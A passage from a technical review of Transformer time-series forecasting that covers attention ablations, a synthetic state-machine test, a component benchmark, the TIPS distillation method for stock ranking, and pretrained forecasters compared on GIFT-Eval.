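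None of the disturbances of attention changed the forecasts much, but disturbing the feed-forward layers made them much worse. The two kinds of disturbance are not quite equivalent. The formula changes only how the attention layer mixes tokens and leaves the trained value and output matrices intact, while noise inside a feed-forward layer corrupts the content itself. The experiment therefore shows that the learned mixing weights hardly matter, but the rest of the attention layer may still contribute to the forecasts.

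In another test, PatchTST's patches were lengthened until one covered the whole window. This turns the model into a feed-forward network, but its accuracy did not drop significantly.

Some models leave out self-attention by design. *RAM* (2024) replaces attention with feed-forward layers, and Liang and colleagues discuss a 2024 model by Dongbin Kim and colleagues that keeps only cross-attention. In cross-attention, future steps supply the queries and past steps supply the keys and values, so past steps are never compared with one another. The model can learn which parts of the past matter for each future step, much as each row of $W$ holds the weights for one future step in the linear forecaster.

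### The state-machine test

The standard benchmarks may contain nothing that attention can exploit, so Liang and colleagues built an artificial series in which it should help. The series is a sine wave with added noise and a triangular bump every 80 steps. The height of each bump depends on a hidden state, which depends only on the state in the previous cycle. To forecast the next bump, a model has to find the latest one, read its height and apply the rule that links one state to the next.

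The window had 336 steps, cut into 21 patches of 16 steps each. Four or five of these patches contained part of a bump. As the window slides along the series, the bumps land in different patches, so fixed weights can't always pick out the latest bump. Content-based weights suit this problem.

PatchTST did not learn the rule. In 51,200 forecasts, it often predicted the wrong bump height even when the state was fully determined. In one example, the next bump should have had height 2, but the model predicted 1 and gave almost no attention to the patch with the latest bump. Across many windows, patches with and without bumps received nearly the same distribution of attention. Most heads spread their weight almost evenly, and using 16 heads instead of one made little difference.

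This is the strongest evidence against attention in PatchTST, because a lack of useful long-range links in the data can't explain the weak result. But it comes from one kind of model and one artificial series. Ordinary training did not find the solution, though attention may still be able to represent it.

### Single-step tokens, normalisation and residual connections

In *A Closer Look at Transformers for Time Series Forecasting*, Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi (2025) studied which parts of Transformers make them accurate. They used artificial datasets and mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. On the standard benchmarks, a variable's own past provided most of the predictive information, and the other variables added little.

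This helps explain why attention between patches of one variable and attention between whole variables get such similar scores. In PatchTST, every token comes from the variable being forecast. In iTransformer, attention mixes the variables, but each variable's embedding already encodes its whole input window, and the residual connection carries that embedding past the attention layer. Both models can therefore forecast from a variable's own past even if attention contributes nothing.

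Chen, Céspedes and Barnaghi also found that residual connections and z-score normalisation are crucial. They checked their findings on healthcare data, but caution that the findings hold largely because the benchmark series are stationary and depend mostly on their own past.

*ReCycle* (2024) argues that Transformers with one time step per token do worse on series with a single variable because each token is a single number, so attention scores reflect the size of the readings and not their similarity. It suggests that earlier designers worked around this problem, perhaps unknowingly, by adding positional encodings and extra features, using convolution, or concentrating on data with several variables. To address it, *ReCycle* compresses the series along its main cycle before applying attention.

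### Explanations for the weak results

Zeng and colleagues' explanation is that self-attention ignores order and that encodings restore too little of it. Their shuffling tests support this for the Transformers of 2022. The explanation fits PatchTST less well, because that model does not need attention even though its patches and output layer preserve order. The theorem on autoregressive data does not depend on missing order.

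A second explanation is that Transformers train badly. In *SAMformer*, Ilbert and colleagues (2024) gave a simple Transformer a linear regression problem it could represent exactly. The model overfitted severely, and it did better when they froze the attention weights at their initial values. When they let attention train, its weight matrix got stuck at the identity. They suspect that training ends in a sharp minimum, where the training error is low but rises steeply if the weights change slightly. Such solutions often perform poorly on new data.

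Their remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights $w$ whose whole neighbourhood has a low error:

$$\min_w\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \text{Loss}(w+\epsilon).$$

Ilbert and colleagues combined sharpness-aware minimization with a shallow Transformer that applies attention between variables. They reported that the resulting model, SAMformer, matched MOIRAI, a large pretrained forecaster, with far fewer parameters. But when Liang and colleagues replaced SAMformer's attention matrix, the error changed by about 2% or less on five datasets, and on three of them some substitute did slightly better. The training method improved the forecasts, but it is unclear whether the model needed attention.

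In 2022, Zeng and colleagues cut the Traffic training data from about 12,300 hours to 8,760, and the errors of FEDformer and Autoformer fell in seven of eight cases. This is hard to explain by ordinary overfitting, because a model that overfits should normally do worse with less data. Zeng and colleagues suggest that one complete year contains clearer patterns than a longer but incomplete period.

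*Curse of Attention* (2024) traces the problem to the value projection, the matrix that produces the value vectors. In a simplified attention network that predicts the next step, this matrix makes the other weights learn some features much faster than others, and the softmax then inevitably gives some important features low scores. This would explain why attention overlooks useful parts of the input, such as the bumps in the state-machine test. Zhou and colleagues, who proved the autoregressive theorem, object that the analysis relies on synthetic assumptions and gives no general lower bound on the error. The analysis also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation in which a very wide network's weights hardly move during training, so it may describe real forecasters poorly.

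Liang and colleagues blame the embedding. A language model's embedding looks up a learned vector for each word, but most forecasters' embeddings just multiply a few numbers by a matrix. PatchTST expands 16 numbers into 128 this way, and attention then multiplies the result by another matrix, so a single matrix could have done both steps. When they froze the embedding at its random starting values, PatchTST's error changed by at most 0.001 on all seven datasets.

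They compared this with the Vision Transformer. Replacing attention with averaging in its first four blocks reduced accuracy from 89.8% to 82.1%, but doing the same in the last four reduced it to 44.2%. They infer that the early blocks build useful representations, mostly through their feed-forward layers, and that attention has something to compare only after that. Adding blocks to PatchTST and iTransformer did not produce the same effect.

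The paper acknowledges a gap in the embedding explanation. With a small feed-forward network as the embedding, PatchTST had an MSE of 0.154 on Weather with attention and 0.155 with averaging, so a nonlinear embedding did not make attention more useful. The paper suggests that a patch of 16 numbers may contain too little information to fill a large representation.

The last explanation is that the benchmarks are easy. If a series mostly repeats its own daily and weekly cycles, a linear map can capture nearly all that is predictable, leaving little for a more flexible model to improve. This fits the near-ties between PatchTST, TSMixer and DLinear on several datasets. To test it, Abdelmalak and colleagues ran the same models on six simulated chaotic systems, including a double pendulum. DLinear came last on five of the six, and its error was 45% to 118% higher than Crossformer's.

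They attribute this to the strong links between the variables in such systems. But a version of Crossformer that treats each variable separately also beat DLinear, with 0.553 against 0.805 on the double pendulum, so the systems' nonlinearity must matter too.

Easy benchmarks explain more of the results than any other single cause, but they can't explain why PatchTST failed to learn the simple rule behind the state-machine series. One of the explanations based on training or embeddings must be at least partly right to account for that failure. We can also learn little from the benchmarks about models pretrained on many series. Brachet, Richard and Hudelot (2026) point out in *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* that recent leading pretrained forecasters are built on Transformers, despite the success of linear models.

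### Which components help

An ablation of a single model does not show whether a finding holds for other designs. In *Beyond Holistic Models*, published in May 2026, Liang, Wang and colleagues (a different team from Liang, Zhu and Sun) presented a benchmark that splits forecasters into 49 components of 11 kinds. For each horizon, they built about 136 models, chosen so that every compatible pair of components appeared together at least once, and tested them on 13 datasets.

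They then estimated each component's own effect on the MSE, standardised so that datasets are comparable. The table gives these effects in standard deviations, and negative values mean lower error.

| Choice | Share of explained variance | Effect on error |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising each window | 63.0% | −1.18 for the common RevIN method |
| Treating variables separately | 11.1% | −0.52 |
| Kind of token | 7.1% | Whole variable −0.25, patch +0.17, compared with single steps |
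| Loss function | 5.4% | Mean absolute error −0.33, compared with MSE |
| Decomposition | 3.2% | Moving average +0.25 |
| Attention between variables | 3.2% | −0.17 |
| Window length | 1.6% | 96 steps −0.12, 512 steps +0.07, compared with 48 |
| Timestamp embedding | 0.1% | −0.05, not significant |

RevIN normalises each window and restores the original scale after forecasting, as PatchTST does. It serves the same purpose as the subtraction in NLinear, and it explains far more of the differences between models than the choice of network does. All parts of the network architecture together explain 8.0% of the variance. A Transformer did 0.14 standard deviations worse than a plain feed-forward network, a gap about an eighth the size of the effect of normalisation.

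The 63% is partly a result of including models with no normalisation, which few forecasters would now build. Leaving normalisation aside, whether a model treats variables separately accounts for 30% of the remaining variance and the network architecture for 22%. So architecture still matters, but less than the amount of research on it would suggest.

Some of the averages contradict findings about individual models. Patches did worse than single steps overall, although PatchTST relies on them. The harm came mainly from models built on pretrained networks, and patches made no significant difference among Transformers. Decomposition raised the error on average, and in Transformers the versions based on FEDformer's mixed moving averages and on Fourier transforms raised it by about half a standard deviation. Decomposition gave large gains in Autoformer's own ablation, but that test did not use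 window normalisation, which, like decomposition, removes the window's average level.

Among the kinds of attention, only FEDformer-type frequency attention beat ordinary self-attention significantly, by 0.25. Auto-Correlation was no better on average, but its error was 0.30 lower on the three most strongly autocorrelated datasets than on the three least autocorrelated.

Liang, Wang and colleagues also trained a model to predict which components would suit a new dataset, and restricted the options to feed-forward networks. An ensemble of the five it ranked highest had the lowest error in 10 of 14 long-horizon comparisons with recent models, including iTransformer and TimeMixer. Averaging five forecasts may explain part of this lead, since the competing models made only one each. But the ensemble contained no attention between time steps, and on ETTh1 its MSE was 0.407, compared with 0.451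 for iTransformer.

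## Which biases suit which data

In the benchmark of 49 components, Auto-Correlation made no difference on average but helped on strongly autocorrelated data. A built-in assumption helps when it fits the series. The harm from a poor fit depends on the amount of training data and on whether training can override the assumption.

### A wrong assumption with little data

Suppose a town's demand follows the same hourly pattern every day, except that it is one unit lower throughout the weekend, and each reading contains independent noise with variance 1. A model that assumes all days are alike estimates 24 hourly averages, while one that assumes only that all weeks are alike estimates 168.

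After $D$ days, the daily model has $D$ readings for each average, so estimation adds $1/D$ to its squared error. Ignoring the weekend adds $\tfrac{5}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{7} = 0.204$. The weekly model has $D/7$ readings for each average, so estimation adds $7/D$, but it has no error from ignoring the weekend. The table shows the expected squared error beyond the unavoidable 1.

| Training data | Daily model | Weekly model |
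|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 4 weeks | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 12 weeks | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 52 weeks | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The daily assumption is wrong from the start, yet it gives better forecasts for the first four weeks. After that the weekly model keeps improving, while the daily model's extra error never falls below 0.204. More generally, fitting $k$ weights to $n$ examples with noise variance $\sigma^2$ adds an error of about $\sigma^2k/n$. A restricted model with $j$ weights and a fixed misfit $B$ is therefore better as long as

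$$n < \frac{\sigma^2(k-j)}{B}.$$

### A daily cycle in exchange rates

A seasonal assumption can make exchange rate forecasts worse from the first day. For example, a model built for hourly data might copy the value from 24 steps earlier, and someone might apply it to daily exchange rates. Such rates roughly follow a random walk, in which each day's value is the previous one plus an independent change. If the changes have variance 1, repeating the latest value gives an expected squared error of 1 for the next day. The seasonal copy gives an error of 24, because it is 24 changes away from the target. Averaged over a 96-day horizon, the error is 48.5 for repeating the latest value and 60 for the seasonal copy. More years of data would not change these errors, because neither method has parameters to fit.

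If the model instead learns a weight $w$ for the old value and $1-w$ for the latest one, its next-day error is $1 + 23w^2$, so training pushes $w$ towards zero. With $n$ training examples, the error in estimating $w$ adds only about $1/n$ to this error, or 0.004 after a year of trading days. A wrong assumption therefore adds little error if the model can learn from the data to ignore it. This may be why PENGUIN's wrong periods did little harm, while Autoformer, which has to average shifted copies of the window, did so badly on Exchange-Rate.

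### TIPS: one student, seven teachers

It is hard to tell from stock returns which bias to build into a model. In *Integrating Inductive Biases in Transformers via Distillation for Financial Time Series Forecasting*, Den, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore train models with different biases and transfer what these models learn to a single model (knowledge distillation). Their method is called TIPS (Transformer with Inductive Prior Synthesis).

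The task is to rank the stocks in a market by their return over five trading days. The input covers 20 days of prices, trading volume and moving averages. Each teacher is a two-layer Transformer with attention of the form

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}+M+B\right)V,$$

where $M$ is a hard mask and $B$ an additive score. There are seven teachers.

- Two represent causality. One lets each day attend only to the past, and the other only to later days within the same window, so neither has access to the returns to be predicted.
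- Two represent locality. One uses patches of two days, and the other uses ALiBi's distance penalty with slopes from 1/256 to 1/4.
- Two represent periodicity. One uses PENGUIN's penalty with periods of 5, 10, 15 and 20 days, and the other learns a score for each lag, which could just as well become a recency bias.
- The last is a plain Transformer, with $M = B = 0$.

Two of the printed formulas look wrong. The backward mask excludes the day itself, so the last day has nothing to attend to. The periodic score is missing its minus sign, so it would favour days half a period away.

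Training then proceeds in three steps.

1. Each teacher learns alone, with the rank correlation between its scores and the true returns as its objective.
2. For each day, the method averages the seven teachers' scores $\bar r$ and turns them into a target distribution over the $S$ stocks:

$$p = (1-\varepsilon)\,\text{softmax}(\bar r/\tau) + \frac{\varepsilon}{S}, \qquad \tau = 0.01,\quad \varepsilon = 0.9.$$

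3. A student with plain attention learns to match $p$ without using the true returns. Its final weights are an average over the last 10 of 20 training epochs.

The low temperature $\tau$ exaggerates small differences, so a stock that leads another by 0.05 in average score gets about 148 times its softmax share. The smoothing term $\varepsilon$ then spreads 90% of the target evenly over all stocks. The student mostly learns which few stocks the teachers jointly rank highest.

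### Results on four stock markets

Den and colleagues trained on 2008–2019 data for two Chinese indices (CSI300 and CSI500), the Japanese Nikkei 225 and the American S&P 500, and tested on 2021–2024. The table shows the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of top-ranked stocks, which is its average return divided by its volatility, so higher is better. TCN is a convolutional network and Mamba is a recurrent state-space model.

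| Model | CSI300 | CSI500 | Nikkei 225 | S&P 500 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Transformer | 0.915 | 1.662 | 0.774 | 1.297 | 1.162 |
| With causality | 1.032 | 1.510 | 0.841 | 1.261 | 1.161 |
| With locality | 0.972 | 1.477 | 0.695 | 1.283 | 1.107 |
| With periodicity | 1.056 | 1.496 | 0.693 | 1.234 | 1.120 |
| TCN | 1.169 | 1.465 | 0.680 | 1.482 | 1.199 |
| Mamba | 0.648 | 0.842 | 0.972 | 1.834 | 1.074 |
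| Seven teachers, averaged | 1.152 | 1.883 | 0.902 | 1.665 | 1.401 |
| TIPS student | 1.343 | 2.010 | 0.958 | 1.506 | 1.454 |

No bias was best in every market. Among the single models without distillation, convolution was best on CSI300, the plain Transformer on CSI500, and recurrence on the other two markets. Mamba also beat the TIPS student on both. PatchTST and DLinear averaged only 0.734 and 0.583, although Den and colleagues trained them with a tenth of the learning rate they used for the simpler architectures.

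The student had the best average and needed no more computation than one plain Transformer, about a seventh of what the teachers need together. Its average annual return was 91%, compared with 59% for an ensemble of five standard architectures. These returns are hard to believe. On the S&P 500 the student returned 191% a year, which would multiply the money about 70-fold over the test period, so the simulated trading probably overstates every model's performance. Trading fees lower the student's average Sharpe ratio to 1.385, but that figure doesn't account for the gap between buying and selling prices.

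Den and colleagues found that a Transformer with both causality and periodicity scored 1.370 on the S&P 500, higher than every single-bias version, and was slightly ahead on CSI500 too. These results contradict their claim of a "merging penalty", which is that a model with two biases consistently does worse than the best model with one. CAPS also gained accuracy by combining several biases in one attention head. Averaging separately trained models did help, scoring 1.227 for causality and periodicity compared with 1.157 for the merged model.

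The ablations suggest that much of the student's advantage comes from how it is trained. Plain distillation gave an average of 1.371, below the teachers' 1.401. The lower temperature raised it to 1.424 and the smoothing to 1.452. A student trained on only the two causality teachers reached 1.451, almost the same as the 1.454 with all seven, so the extra biases added very little. The ablations don't include a student trained on seven plain Transformers, which would show whether different biases are needed at all.

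The student also appears to change its behaviour with the market. In all four markets, its chosen stocks resembled those of a gated recurrent network more on its most profitable days than on its least profitable ones. The differences in similarity were small (0.046 to 0.087), and sorting days by profit afterwards can't show that the student detected the conditions in advance.

Stock data are an extreme test because they give a bias very little structure to match. Wang and colleagues describe white noise as a series whose autocorrelation is close to zero at every lag except zero. Weekly returns in these markets come close to this, with a correlation between successive weeks of −0.013 to 0.006, so differences between markets may partly be luck.

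### Built-in biases in pretrained forecasters

TIPS builds in the assumptions by hand. The alternative is to train one model on so many series that it can learn which assumption suits each window. Such pretrained models, also called time series foundation models, forecast a new series "zero-shot", without further training on it. These are the main designs of 2024–2026.

| Model | Token | How information moves through time |
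|---|---|---|
| Chronos | One value, rounded to a bin | T5 encoder–decoder |
| Chronos-Bolt | Patch | T5 encoder–decoder |
| Moirai (first version) | Patch, several sizes | Two-way attention |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Patch | Causal attention |
| Timer-XL | Patch | Causal attention with rotary positions |
| PatchTST-FM | Patch of 16 steps | Two-way attention with learned positions |
| Toto 2.0 | Patch of 32 steps | Causal attention |
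| TimesFM-3 | Patch of 32 steps | Causal attention |
| TiRex | Patch | Recurrence (xLSTM) |
| FlowState | One step | Recurrence (state-space model) |
| TTM | Patch | Feed-forward mixing |

Nearly all of these pretrained models use patches. *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) describes Chronos-Bolt as a faster, patch-based successor to Chronos, which generated its forecast token by token. TimesFM-3, announced at the end of August (Jain and Sen, *TimesFM-3*, 2026), alternates causal attention over time with attention between variables, as does Toto 2.0. According to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), TimesFM-3 also removes a linear trend from strongly trending inputs, which is the closest any of these models comes to series decomposition. These descriptions don't include decay masks or autocorrelation layers.

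Papers agree less on causal masks. *Timer-XL* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) argues that two-way attention conflicts with the direction of forecasting, and its experiments favoured the causal version. But PatchTST-FM, the plain Transformer in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, has no causal mask and performs as well as the leading models. Timer-XL also uses rotary position embeddings for time but leaves the variables unordered, with only two learned numbers to distinguish a variable's own past from that of the others.

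Several recent models instead share a training method, contiguous patch masking, which hides runs of consecutive patches and trains the model to fill the gap. To forecast, the model treats the future as one more gap. The method came from TiRex. Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) note in *Toto 2.0* that it suits a Transformer better, because attention fills all the hidden patches in one pass while a recurrent model has to step through them. Their best setting hid up to 16 patches in a row, compared with 5 for TiRex.

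### Rankings on GIFT-Eval

GIFT-Eval, the usual zero-shot benchmark, contains 97 forecasting tasks from areas such as energy, retail, weather and finance. Chen and Wang recorded these results in July 2026. The score is the error of the forecast quantiles relative to that of a forecast that copies the last season, and lower is better.

| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the last season | None | 1.000 |
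| Auto-ARIMA | Each series | 0.912 |
| DeepAR (recurrent) | Each dataset | 0.853 |
| DLinear (linear) | Each dataset | 0.846 |
| N-BEATS (feed-forward) | Each dataset | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.485 |

The gap between DLinear and the pretrained Transformers is far larger than any gap on the standard benchmarks. Part of it may come from the scoring method. With Gaussian errors, a forecast with correct quantiles scores about 30% lower (better) than a single-value forecast, which is what DLinear normally produces. Correcting for this would still leave DLinear at about 0.6.

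Pretrained models without attention also rank high. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that on 9 April Chronos-2 was first in the pretrained ranking and a model from the small TTM family was fifth. The TIME benchmark uses datasets chosen because earlier models are unlikely to have trained on them. On this benchmark, the recurrent TiRex had a mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of 0.681, against 0.660 for Chronos-2, 0.667 for TimesFM-2.5 and 0.701 for Moirai-2.0.

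A pretrained model can use one set of weights to handle series that need opposite assumptions, which a fixed rule cannot do. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) divides GIFT-Eval's short-horizon tasks into eight groups. Repeating the latest value beat copying the last season in three groups, and copying the last season was better in the other five, by 41% in one of them. TimesFM-3 beat both rules in all eight, with errors 0.51 to 0.70 times those of the seasonal copy. TimesFM-3 had the lowest error in six groups and Toto 2.0 in two, mostly by small margins.

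These rankings can't show which architecture is best, because the models differ in almost everything else. Moirai-2.0 has 14 million parameters and uses up to 512 past steps, while the largest Toto 2.0 has 2.5 billion and uses 4,096. TimesFM-3 trained on more than a trillion time points, including Wikipedia page views and Google searches, while Toto 2.0 trained only on computer monitoring data and artificial series. Chronos rounds values and predicts a category, but most of its successors use a quantile loss.

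Overlap between training and test data is another problem. The PatchTST-FM team trained a second version on a corpus that included series from datasets in 23 of GIFT-Eval's 97 tasks. It scored best of all the models compared, but on the other 74 tasks its lead over the first version, trained without those series, was smaller, and on one measure the first version did slightly better. Khwaja and colleagues kept public data out of Toto 2.0's pretraining, but they chose the training mixture and other settings using results on GIFT-Eval's validation data, so the benchmark still influenced the model.

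### Different architectures on the same data

*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* also contains the most direct test of architecture. Its four models are about the same size and were trained on the same data for the same number of steps, with the same context length and batch size. Both measures are relative to the seasonal copy.

| Model | How patches exchange information | Parameters | MASE | Quantile error |
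|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 33 million | 0.731 | 0.509 |
| MLP-Mixer | Fixed weights for each position | 30 million | 0.745 | 0.518 |
| Mamba-2, both directions | Recurrence | 37 million | 0.755 | 0.518 |
| CNN | Convolution | 30 million | 0.791 | 0.555 |

Attention performed best, but the feed-forward and recurrent models were within 2% of it on quantile error. The mixer's weights don't depend on the content of the patches, so its result fits the ablations of the pretrained Timer, where replacing attention with a plain average caused little loss of accuracy. The researchers trained each model only once and built the training recipe around the Transformer, which may account for part of the Transformer's lead.

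Convolution did clearly worse than the Transformer, with a 9% higher quantile error. In the default version, the stacked kernels reach 82 patches (1,312 steps) to either side, while the context holds 8,192 steps. This makes locality a hard limit, which seems to hurt more than it helps with this much data.

Training choices mattered at least as much as the architecture. In the larger Transformer, hiding runs of eight patches instead of scattered patches cut the MASE from 0.750 to 0.696, and extending the context from 2,048 to 8,192 steps cut it from 0.721 to 0.696. Training on a mix of real and artificial series worked better than training on either alone. None of the four models was linear, so it remains unknown how far a pretrained linear model would fall behind.

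### Biases that remain after pretraining

Some built-in biases persist after large-scale training. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) studied Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, which have the same T5 backbone, similar sizes and similar training data. Chronos-Bolt, the newer model, did better on standard benchmarks, but other researchers found the original Chronos more accurate on chaotic systems.

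Yu and colleagues trace part of the difference to patches. They prove that an embedding layer maps patches with similar frequencies into a small shared subspace, and that a random embedding maps slow and fast patches into nearly perpendicular subspaces. Attention can then favour one kind of patch over the other. Because slow waves dominate most series, the trained query and key matrices aligned with the slow patches. On a signal made of a slow and a fast wave, a version of Chronos-Bolt with 16-step patches largely missed the fast wave, while a version with single-step tokens captured more of it.

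The loss function also adds a bias. If the next value is equally likely to be 0 or 10, a model trained on squared error learns to predict 5, which never occurs. Chronos instead assigns probabilities to bins of values, so it can put half the probability on each outcome. This helps with a chaotic system that jumps between two states. Predicting the average is better if the only aim is to minimize squared error.

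Larger models reduce some of these errors. Khwaja and colleagues found that Toto 2.0's average rank on GIFT-Eval improved with each increase in size from 4 million to 2.5 billion parameters, though the three largest models also trained for longer and on more data. The gains were modest among the largest models, where the average rank improved from 21.4 to 20.3 as the model grew eightfold. PatchTST-FM's average rank was 23.1.

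They also tested the models on an artificial signal with periods of 20, 100 and 500 steps, forecasting 8,192 steps ahead, twice the length of the training context. The smallest model's forecast went flat or noisy. The two largest kept the pattern, but even the largest lost some of the structure. A correctly fitted seasonal model would continue the signal cleanly, and it needs six weights if the three periods are known.
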